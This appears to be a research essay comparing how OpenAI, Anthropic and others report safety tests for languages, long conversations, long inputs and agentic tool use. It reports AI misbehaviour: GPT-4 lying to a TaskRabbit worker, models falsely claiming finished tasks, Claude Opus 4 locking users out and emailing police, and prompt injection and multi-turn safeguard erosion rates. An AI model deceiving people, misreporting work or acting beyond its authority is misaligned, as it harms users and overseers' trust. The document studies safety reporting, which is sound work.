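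The transcripts suggest that one improvement was in noticing when a user keeps reframing a request. In one test about weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 told the user, "I notice this is the fifth reframing in our conversation." A single-turn test can't measure this skill because the user makes only one attempt.

### What a small failure rate per turn adds up to

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, independently of the other turns. The chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* turns is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 14% for 15 turns. For 50 turns it is about 39%, even though the model's 99% harmless response rate would look excellent in a card.

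The same formula gives a rough check on Anthropic's results. For each model, the table shows how many 15-turn conversations would fail if every turn failed independently at the model's single-turn rate in English.

| Model | Single-turn failures | Expected over 15 independent turns | Reported multi-turn failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.78% | 24% | 20–40% in several areas |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 17% | 3–22% in the three areas above |
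| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71% | 10% | Below 5% in the large majority of areas |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41% | 6% | Below 5% in most areas |

(The single-turn rates also add to the record on languages. Anthropic ran that test only in English for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November, Anthropic ran it in six languages and published a rate for each, which it had not done for Claude 4. Claude Opus 4.1's harmless response rate ranged from 98.52% in Korean to 99.52% in Arabic, so the gaps between these languages were small, at least in languages with plenty of text available.)

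This comparison is crude. The single-turn prompts are blatant requests, while the purpose of the multi-turn cases is hidden and many messages in a conversation contain no harmful request. Anthropic also doesn't define a turn. If each user or model message counts as one, the model replies only seven or eight times in 15 turns, and the expected figures fall by nearly half.

Still, a model can have a high multi-turn failure rate simply because it has more chances to fail. That could explain much of Claude Sonnet 4's 20–40% rate, rather than its safeguards wearing down during the conversation. The newer models failed less often than they would have if each turn were independent, perhaps because the earlier messages helped them see what the user was after.

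The assumption of independence is convenient but doubtful. A model that has given one harmful answer may follow that precedent, so failures would cluster in the same conversations. Users also adapt, dropping the approaches that fail and pursuing the ones that work. The instructions at the start of a conversation may have less influence after a hundred messages. But a model may also become more suspicious as the attempts accumulate, as Claude Opus 4.5 did at the fifth reframing.

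If failures at different turns are dependent, an average failure rate of 1% per turn over 50 turns is compatible with anything from 1% to 50% of conversations having at least one failure. The share is 1% if one conversation in a hundred fails at every turn and the rest never fail, and 50% if no conversation fails more than once. The 39% figure assumes independence and is a reference point within this range.

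A short test can't reveal how often a model fails later in a conversation. A model that fails 5% of 15-turn conversations would fail about 16% of 50-turn ones if every turn carried the same independent risk of failure, but about 33% if that risk rose to 1% per turn after the fifteenth turn.

To tell them apart, a developer would have to publish the turn at which each failure occurred, or run much longer conversations. Anthropic published one relevant example, which goes against the idea of gradual wear. In a few runs of a case involving part of a gun design file, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped at first and refused only once it identified the file.

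The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, worried that the 15 turns in Anthropic's test were too few, particularly for self-harm, delusions and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The cases reported in the press ran much longer, and a gradual breakdown of the model's resistance seemed central to them. He acknowledged that each additional turn makes a test more expensive. His point seems right for those risks. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will probably get them or give up within 15 turns, but a harmful attachment may take weeks to form, so a test this short would probably miss it.

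### Other developers, and the cards of 2026

OpenAI's first multi-turn safeguard scores appear to be in the GPT-5 card of August 2025. The card added the harder "highly multiturn" test set mentioned earlier, with a score for each category of harm, but OpenAI did not give the number of turns. In an addendum that October, it added scores for emotional reliance, a subject it had put off in the GPT-4o card fourteen months before. It also estimated in a post that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations, but did not say how long the conversations were.

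Meta's earlier paper on the Llama 3 models, from July 2024, used safety test sets that mixed single-turn and multi-turn prompts, so its violation rates partly reflect conversations. Meta did not report the two separately, which causes the same problem as reporting one refusal rate for "multiple languages". Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro mostly give safety results as changes from an earlier model, with no separate figure for long conversations.

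Multi-turn testing has become routine enough in Anthropic's 2026 cards to appear in the opening summaries. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn cases on tracking and surveillance to keep up with how people misuse models. For Claude Opus 5, it added multi-turn cases on election integrity and found that the model's answers in conversation were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable.

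For Claude Mythos 5.1, it helped to report both single-turn and multi-turn results, because either alone would have given readers the wrong impression of the other. Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did, but performed about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests.

### What recall tests measure

Developers have published results on long inputs since at least 2023, but most measure whether the model can find information. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* (November 2023) accompanied an increase in the model's maximum input from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text. It reported that Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers about long documents than its predecessor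 and was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. The appendix reports no test of whether the model refuses harmful requests in or about a long document.

The best-known test of this kind is "needle in a haystack". For Claude 3, Anthropic inserted a sentence into a collection of unrelated documents and asked a question that only that sentence could answer. It drew the sentence from a pool of 30 and used two collections, one of essays by the investor Paul Graham and one of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. It ran 20 variations for each combination of collection length, up to 200,000 tokens, and sentence position. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence 99.4% of the time on average, and 98.3% at 200,000 tokens.

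These figures measure recall, not safeguards, so 98.3% is not a harmless response rate. Models sometimes declined to answer, which counted as a failure to recall, so Anthropic started the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" to make refusals less common. This is a sensible way to measure memory, but it reduced the refusals that a safeguard test would measure.

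Better recall makes the missing safeguard test more important. At 200,000 tokens, Claude 2.1 found the sentence 92.7% of the time, and by June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it 99.7% of the time. A model that overlooks a harmful instruction on page 350 won't follow it, but one that finds nearly everything has to recognize the instruction as harmful and decline to follow it.

Anthropic already had most of what it needed for such a test. It could have replaced the hidden sentence with a harmful request, varied the length and position as before, and charted refusals instead of recall. But the request would look out of place. When Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming and startups, it remarked that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to test its attention. A model that recognizes a planted request might be more likely to refuse it than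 a request that fits its surroundings, so the test could make the safeguards look better than they are.

Long inputs are also expensive to test. A 200,000-token input contains about 4,000 times as much text as a 50-token request, so it would be very expensive to run tens of thousands of prompts at that length, as Anthropic did with short single-turn refusal prompts in 2025. A few hundred would still have given a usable rate, as the 378 image conversations did.

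Anthropic did use long inputs in some of its safety work on Claude 3. It gave the model a 200,000-token context window when testing for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could copy itself or help with bioweapons. But these were capability tests, and Anthropic ran them on a version of the model that refused less.

### Safeguard tests on long inputs

In April 2024, a month after it released Claude 3, Anthropic published research showing that very long inputs can weaken a model's safeguards. The company therefore knew about this problem, and how to test for it, before it published the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum that June. The addendum reports recall at 200,000 tokens and refusals on ordinary prompts, but not refusals on very long inputs. Based on the addendum, Anthropic may have run that test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left out the results, or it may have relied on earlier work.

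Meta's Llama 3 paper, published in July 2024, shows what a developer could include. Meta gave the model long documents containing information that someone could misuse, then asked questions about them to see whether the documents made the model more willing to answer unsafely. A second test covered the weakness Anthropic had described in April. Meta also trained the model to resist that weakness and reported that this worked with little loss of helpfulness. For both tests, Meta charted how often its largest model broke the rules, alongside results for two unnamed competing systems. It measured wrongful refusals only on the questions about documents.

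Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, a family of models built for inputs of a million tokens or more, also covers safety on long inputs. Google adapted the needle test by hiding adversarial text inside a long input, and described this work as a first step.

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI mentioned longer inputs mainly as something that could increase users' dependence on the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, when the version for developers accepted up to a million tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-4o. It later explained the missing card by saying that the model brought no new "ways of interacting", which is true if that means text, images or sound. For testing, though, an eightfold increase in input length is a substantial change, and refusal scores on short prompts don't show how well the safeguards work on much longer ones.

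### The three dates for each condition

The table gives the three dates for each condition, limited to safeguards. A dash means that no clear statement has turned up.

| Condition | Developer | Acknowledged weaker safeguards | Mentioned a safeguard test | Published a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | OpenAI | August 2025 | August 2024 | August 2025, turns not given |
| Long conversations | Anthropic | May 2025 | March 2024, with images | March 2024, with images, turns not given; September 2025, up to 15 turns |
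| Long conversations | Meta | – | July 2024 | July 2024, mixed with single-turn prompts |
| Long inputs | OpenAI | – | Not in the GPT-4o card | Not in the GPT-4o card |
| Long inputs | Anthropic | April 2024 | April 2024, in research | Not in the cards for Claude 2.1, Claude 3 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Long inputs | Meta | July 2024 | July 2024 | July 2024 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both described multi-turn tests a year or more before they acknowledged in writing that safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on, which is the reverse of the usual order. OpenAI acknowledged this in a public statement in August 2025. The companies may have found little at first, or found the weakness and not mentioned it.

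The first explanation is harder to accept for OpenAI, because Microsoft had described a related problem before GPT-4 came out. In February 2023, Microsoft reported that its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, could give answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it soon limited sessions to five turns. Those failures were mostly about tone, so OpenAI could have regarded them as separate from refusals, but it almost certainly knew that its model behaved differently in long conversations.

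## What the cards say about models acting with tools

The first of these cards includes a test of tool use, so tool use looks better covered than languages or long conversations. In that test, the Alignment Research Center checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself. This measured only capability, not how the model would behave with tools when working for an ordinary user or a criminal.

An assistant with access to someone's email shows how far apart these questions are.

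- Capability: could the assistant run a phishing campaign?
- Harmful users: will it run one when its user asks?
- Honest users: while it sorts an honest user's inbox, will it delete the wrong folder, or obey a stranger's instructions in one of the emails?

Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. A good result on one question about tool use is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that lacks the skill to copy itself can still send a private document to the wrong person.

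### GPT-4 and the replication test

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to several versions of it. ARC ran the model in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding its traces on the server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found the model "ineffective" at replicating itself. The system card does not report the number of attempts or steps.

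In one famous task, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's full report describes a lot of human help, with a person suggesting and facilitating the model's actions. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie, but weak evidence that it could have planned the scheme alone.

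ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which OpenAI said was better at solving problems and could take in longer inputs. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions, so the test probably understated what the released model could do. OpenAI wrote that "a reliable judgement" would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without either.

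By the definitions given earlier, OpenAI deprioritized even this question, because it knew of the risk but relied on a limited test of outdated versions. The decision is easy to defend, because the early versions were far from succeeding. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, an independent nonprofit. The next OpenAI model on METR's list of evaluation reports is GPT-4o, in August 2024.

The GPT-4 card describes one other test with tools. A tester connected the model to a literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing tool, and the model found substitutes for a leukemia drug that were available to buy. OpenAI noted that someone could do the same with dangerous compounds, and that people seeking weapons might benefit from combining GPT-4 with web browsing and other tools. So by March 2023, OpenAI had described how a harmful user could use a model with tools. But because the tester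 started from a harmless drug, the test showed what GPT-4 could do for such a user without checking whether it would refuse.

### Capability tests in 2024 and early 2025

For Claude 3, in March 2024, Anthropic set five tasks that an AI surviving on its own might need to do, such as stealing login keys from a mock service and writing a program that spreads between unprotected computers. It decided in advance that success on at least half of the tasks, in at least one attempt out of ten, would count as a warning sign. Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of the five. It passed a simplified version of one task, which involved setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service.

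Ten attempts are few for this purpose, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Anthropic also sometimes stopped earlier when the model was making no progress. It partly compensated by repeating the tests over several rounds, with better prompting each time, and by using a version of the model that refused less.

OpenAI ran 100 trials of replication tasks on GPT-4o. The model succeeded in none, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. It passed the automatic grader in a few trials, but people who read the transcripts found that it had not done the task. OpenAI also gave it 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

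METR then gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and other areas, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. METR ran these tests after OpenAI had released the text version of the model, so the result couldn't have affected that release. Similarly, METR dates its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to October 2024, four months after the model came out.

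The table gives the conditions of the main capability tests.

| Model and card date | Tasks | Environment | Steps and attempts | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Replication | Program that runs code | Not given | Early versions |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 5 autonomy tasks | Custom, with relevant tools | 10 attempts, sometimes fewer | One that refused less |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 172 hacking tasks | Linux command line | 30 rounds, 10 attempts | Not given |
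| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Replication | Relevant tools | 100 trials in total | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Everyday computer tasks | Desktop, seen in screenshots | 15 or 50 steps | Upgraded model |
| Operator, January 2025 | Replication | Mac desktop | 400 steps, 10 attempts | Before safeguards |

The last two rows show how much these conditions matter. In October 2024, Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that it could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. On OSWorld, a public set of computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of tasks with the standard limit of 15 steps, and 22% with a better prompt and 50 steps. People complete about 72%.

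Operator, OpenAI's first agent for browsing the web on a user's behalf, used a model built on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts, but Operator, working through a screen and a cursor, succeeded in only 10% and kept misreading long strings of characters. On another task, starting a server from a prepared software package, Operator's success rate rose from 0% to 90% once OpenAI wrote more detailed instructions. A low score on a capability test may therefore reflect the interface or the prompt more than the model's ability.

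Anthropic decided that its existing tests were enough to rule out extreme risks from computer use, so it did not design new ones. OpenAI's results three months later suggest that the decision was reasonable, since working through a screen made self-replication harder.

### Harmful users

The October 2024 addendum on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to be the first Anthropic card to report testing what a malicious user could get a model to do with tools. Anthropic's testers found several ways to abuse computer use, including creating accounts in bulk and getting around age checks, but judged none of these risks imminent. The addendum doesn't report how many attempts the testers made or how often the model refused.

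The addendum also affects the dates given earlier for language testing. Anthropic tested both of its new models for harmful responses in English, Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, seven months before the Claude 4 card mentioned a refusal test in "multiple languages". Anthropic published no rates by language and didn't say whether the computer-use testers worked in languages other than English.

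OpenAI published a refusal rate for Operator, its first such product. Operator refused 97% of the time on a set of harmful tasks such as buying illegal goods, and it refused every request to search for sensitive personal data. In some of these tests, the harmful request came partway through a conversation, so OpenAI was testing two conditions at once. The rate covers the model alone and doesn't count Operator's blocking of certain websites, which gave users some protection when the model failed to refuse.

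OpenAI initially tuned Operator to be especially careful, so it responded properly to only 55% of the harmless requests on OpenAI's standard test for chatbots, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. In May, OpenAI replaced the model with one based on o3. According to OpenAI (2025), the new model refused every harmful task in the same three categories and wrongly refused 13% of harmless agentic tasks, down from 30%.

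Anthropic continued to describe malicious computer use in words rather than numbers. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025) reports that the model was more likely than its predecessor to continue with some harmful requests, and sometimes looked for a legitimate reason behind them. In May, Anthropic reported much the same about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For both releases, it had test scenarios based partly on real cases of abuse, so it could presumably have counted the failures.

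Anthropic published scores for malicious coding in the Claude 4 card. The test had 150 requests that clearly broke Anthropic's rules, plus two sets of 50 requests near the borderline, some harmful and some not. Without additional safeguards, Claude Opus 4 scored 88%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 85%. With safeguards, both Claude 4 models scored close to 100%.

Each of these scores is an average over the three sets, not a refusal rate, and the borderline sets were partly meant to check that the models did not refuse too much. If Anthropic gave each set equal weight, Claude Opus 4 could have handled as few as 64% of the clearly prohibited requests properly and still averaged 88%, since (64 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 88. If it weighted the sets by size, the minimum is 80%. The true figure is probably well above both minimums, because borderline requests are usually harder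 to get right.

The Claude 4 card also describes a failure found in testing before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would readily follow a system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, even to do things like plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic traced the problem partly to a dataset that it had accidentally left out of training. After restoring the dataset and making other changes, it considered the problem largely solved.

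OpenAI says the "highly multiturn" test set in the GPT-5 card first appeared with ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. Its first scores for long conversations therefore probably date from July, not from August as stated earlier.

### Mistakes made for honest users

OpenAI tested how often Operator made harmful mistakes by giving it 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, without safeguards. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

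With 100 tasks, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. At 13%, and if errors are independent, someone who gives Operator ten tasks has a 75% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.87¹⁰). OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask for confirmation before it bought something or sent an email. On 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%, which would bring the chance of at least one error in ten tasks to about 12%. The reduction depends on users reading what they approve, and the card doesn't report how often they do.

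The card seems to be OpenAI's first to measure ordinary mistakes by an agent. OpenAI's o1 card, published a month earlier, included tests by the nonprofit Apollo Research, but those tested whether the model would scheme against the people in charge of it.

An agent can also misreport what it has done. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave models impossible coding tasks, such as ones that needed network access the model didn't have, and browsing tasks with deliberately broken tools. It counted how often the models gave deceptive answers, such as claiming to have finished. GPT-5's reasoning model did so in 17% of the coding tasks and 11% of the browsing tasks, compared with 47% and 61% for the older o3. OpenAI had released o3 in April, nearly four months before it published these rates.

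Anthropic described a rarer problem in the Claude 4 card. If a user was doing something seriously wrong and Claude Opus 4 had instructions to "take initiative", the model would often act boldly, locking the user out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information might do this to a user who had done nothing wrong, and it advised users to be careful with such instructions. In 2026, the company reported unintended actions by Claude on real websites.

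### Prompt injection

In the October 2024 addendum, Anthropic said it had built test sets of prompt injection attacks and trained its models to resist them, but it gave no results. It also defined prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, so the tests may have had little to do with hostile web pages. For computer use, it advised customers to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and have a person supervise sensitive tasks. This advice shows that Anthropic knew of the risk to honest users and did not think its training was enough to protect them.

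The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card is the first from Anthropic to report how often a model resists attacks while using tools. Anthropic tested the model on 176 tasks that each contained an attack, in settings such as coding, web browsing and email. The model resisted 74% of the attacks by itself. With further training and a system that stops the model when it detects an attack, the figure rose to 88%, with false alarms in 0.5% of cases. Anthropic made the attacks deliberately hard, and many of them did not yet exist outside its tests. The 12% failure rate is therefore probably higher than users would have experienced at the time.

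For Claude 4, Anthropic expanded the test to about 600 scenarios.

| Attacks prevented | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| With safeguards | 88% | 86% | 89% |

Without safeguards, the new models appear slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the Sonnet 3.7 figures are identical to those from the earlier set of 176 tasks, so Anthropic may have carried them over without rerunning the test. If it did, the models' figures aren't strictly comparable, and the small differences could be noise.

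OpenAI's test for Operator gave broadly similar results. OpenAI reported that 23% of the attacks succeeded against the first version and 20% against the version based on o3. These rates are for the model by itself. OpenAI relied mainly on a separate monitor that pauses Operator if it detects something suspicious on the screen, and the company had left that monitor unchanged. The two companies used different attacks, so it's not possible to say whose agent was safer.

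An average over many attacks also has limited meaning when attackers can choose which one to use. Someone who finds an attack that works on Claude Opus 4 can put it on a thousand web pages, and the 89% failure rate across all attacks will not protect the people who visit those pages. The average is more useful for tracking one developer's progress, if the test stays the same.

The GPT-5 card reports separate prompt injection tests for hostile text in web pages, in the output of other tools and in coding. OpenAI also described a safeguard outside the model. After GPT-5 reads from a connected service, such as a user's email, it can open only saved copies of web pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract the user's data. OpenAI said it was keeping some other defenses secret because attackers would adapt to them.

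Google and xAI also covered prompt injection in 2025. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 includes automated attacks on the model, and when Google announced Gemini 3 that November, it said the model was more resistant to prompt injection. xAI published its card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after releasing the model, and used public benchmarks to test the model on both harmful agentic requests and prompt injection.

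Anthropic and OpenAI didn't report some of the conditions of these safeguard tests. Neither gave the maximum number of steps, although the OSWorld results show that the limit can change what a model gets done, and an attack might succeed only late in a task. Neither named the language of the tests, though the examples they printed are in English. OpenAI's outside testers for Operator came from twenty countries and spoke two dozen languages, but OpenAI didn't say which languages they used in testing. OpenAI also asked them to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes worked with mock websites and emails. It acknowledged that their findings might not reflect the worst cases.

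### The three dates for each question

The table gives the latest possible dates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Question | Developer | Acknowledged the risk | Mentioned a test | Published a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI | March 2023 | March 2023 | August 2024 |
| Capability | Anthropic | September 2023 | March 2023, in METR's list | March 2024 |
| Harmful users | OpenAI | March 2023 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
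| Harmful users | Anthropic | October 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025, for coding |
| Honest users | OpenAI | March 2023 | March 2023, in an announcement | January 2025 |
| Honest users | Anthropic | October 2024 | October 2024 | February 2025 |

OpenAI made the announcement in the table nine days after GPT-4's release, when it introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services. It wrote that its testers had found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection if released without safeguards. OpenAI therefore knew about prompt injection, and had tested for it by hand, almost two years before the Operator card.

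Neither company was late in publishing safeguard tests for agents that operate a computer. Both published some with their first such product, and earlier models were probably too unreliable to do much damage that way. The record is weaker for simpler kinds of tool use. In March 2024, Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as excelling at tool use and suited to custom workflows, but the only agentic safety tests in its card measure capability.

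One likely reason is that the companies had made commitments about capability. Anthropic's safety policy required it to test for autonomy and to strengthen protections if a model reached a set threshold. OpenAI's policy barred it from releasing a model that it still rated "high" risk for autonomy or hacking after safeguards. The Claude 4 card gives no comparable threshold for prompt injection, so readers can't tell what score, if any, would have delayed the release.

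## What side-by-side surveys of the cards found

Several research groups have compared many developers' documents against a single checklist, because a few well-known cards can't show whether an omission is unusual. Most of these checklists cover risks, so they are of limited use for counting test conditions. Two surveys counted languages in safety testing, and one covers agents that use tools. We found no survey that counts conversation turns or input length in safety reports.

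### What an empty cell means

In a typical survey, researchers look for each item on their list in every developer's public documents and mark it as present, partly present or absent. Readers can then compare disclosure across companies. An "absent" mark is as hard to interpret as an omission from a card, and the developer may also have published the result where the researchers didn't look.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four of the 30 agents made substantive comments.

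*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) covers the public cards of 14 image and video generators. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had card sections dedicated to child safety and abuse imagery. The paper warns against concluding that the other developers had no safeguards.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) compared public evidence on ten models and were similarly careful to describe the differences they found as differences in documentation, "not developer intent or investment". Like the other surveys here, theirs can establish that a result was missing from the public record, but not whether the developer deprioritized the test or left it unreported.

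The date of a survey also matters, because developers report some results after a model's release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counts 1,302 evaluation results reported at release and 191 reported later. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, came out a year and a half after the model. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive.

A survey's entry for a model can also change when the model hasn't. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no mention of the tools or repeated attempts Google DeepMind used in dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By November, the institute's table listed both. Google may have published more in the meantime, or the institute may have searched more widely. In November, the institute used a separate research paper for some details missing from Google's card.

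### Checklists built around risks

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models. They used a search engine to collect public documents, then had three language models rate each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and took the majority vote. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Their checklist has eight sections, with the most weight on safety evaluation (25%) and critical risks (20%). (The text gives 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36.)

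Across all the models, the largest losses were for deception (148 of 200 available points, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each item is worth four points per model.

None of the items covers a test's language, number of turns, input length or tool use. The closest is "token count", which is part of the description of a model's inputs and outputs. A developer could therefore get full marks for jailbreaks by describing single-turn English tests in detail. xAI and Anthropic both scored about 80%, although their cards differ greatly in how much they explain about how the companies ran their tests.

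*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader assessment of developers, has five indicators on risks and five on mitigations. They cover, for example, which risks a developer considered and how it evaluated them. Two new indicators cover risk evaluations by outsiders. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the index's average score fell from the year before, but we can't tell from a lower average which test conditions companies left out.

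The Future of Life Institute organized its November 2025 table of dangerous-capability tests in the same way. The table covers eight companies and four areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, and scheming or misalignment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have entries in all four areas, xAI in three and Meta in two. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no entries.

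A table of dangerous capabilities can leave out other kinds of safety testing. DeepSeek has blank entries in this one, although it had already published safety results for R1 in 50 languages, which have no obvious place in the table.

### How developers ran the tests

Other checklists have items on methods, which are closer to test conditions. One is STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against it, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

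Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to respond. STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, and the results are out of 23. Of these, 16 were each met at least partially by at least one report, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met the other seven, even partially.

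One of those seven was a sufficiently detailed account of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing power and other help that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. All three reports were weak on this point. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers may not have thought the missing items were important at the time, or that practical constraints may have discouraged disclosure. For instance, details of elicitation might help attackers or have commercial value. These two explanations roughly match the distinction between missed and unreported failures, and the reports don't show which is right.

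In one example from the comparison, an easier test format hid a newer model's improvement. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test with one correct answer to pick per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

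STREAM also has criteria for the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during testing, and results under alternative conditions. It has no separate criterion for language, number of turns or input length. It covers capability tests rather than refusals, and excludes red teaming, so a developer could meet every criterion without reporting how well its safeguards work in conversation.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar comparison across eight companies. The November table starts from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires elicitation that suits a model's expected use. The code's examples include tools, prompts and computing power. The table has entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and marks the other five companies "Not Mentioned".

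Even these entries depend on the Future of Life Institute's judgment. xAI's entry was blank, although according to the institute's other November table, xAI ran its cybersecurity tests with software that lets the model act as an agent. A tick for tools in either table refers to capability tests, not safeguard tests.

The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026; a different project from *EvalCards*), covers mostly benchmark scores. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, was missing from 93.9%.

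For agentic benchmarks, the evaluation plan and run limits were missing in every case. This fits the earlier finding that Anthropic and OpenAI did not report the maximum number of steps in their agentic safeguard tests. However, the 100% gap may partly reflect how the database imports results, since many come from leaderboards rather than full reports.

For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers filled in none of the basic settings, while outsiders filled in an average of 16.6%. The database has no required field for the language of a test and leans toward English-language benchmarks.

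### Languages and tools

Of the four conditions, languages have the clearest count. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 of them with downloadable weights. About 15 of the 23 reported at least one multilingual benchmark, but only four reported multilingual safety tests: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between capability and safeguard tests in the individual cards therefore seems to be common.

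I would treat the figure of four as approximate. Uppadhyay and colleagues wrote that the developers of the other 19 either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests. That doesn't describe Llama 3 or Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers published safety results by language, or GPT-5, whose standard refusal test covered several languages. Either these models weren't in the sample or the count is too low. Uppadhyay and colleagues also treated unreported tests as if they hadn't been run.

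Part of the problem may be a shortage of ready-made safety tests in low-resource languages. Across 242 multilingual datasets, the same researchers found only about 25 combinations of a dataset and a language that tested safety or toxicity, almost all in languages with plenty of text. But large developers write many of their own tests, so the shortage only partly excuses the gap.

*RedVox* (2026) found a similar pattern in the documents for 38 models that process speech. Documents for only 11 of the models report a safety evaluation in identified languages, and those evaluations are overwhelmingly in English. Documents for another three address safety without specifying the languages.

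The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has acknowledged the gap. It wrote in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that multilingual testing "remains limited" and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages. But the Forum published this brief in July 2026, so it is weak evidence of what any of the companies knew when they released their earlier models.

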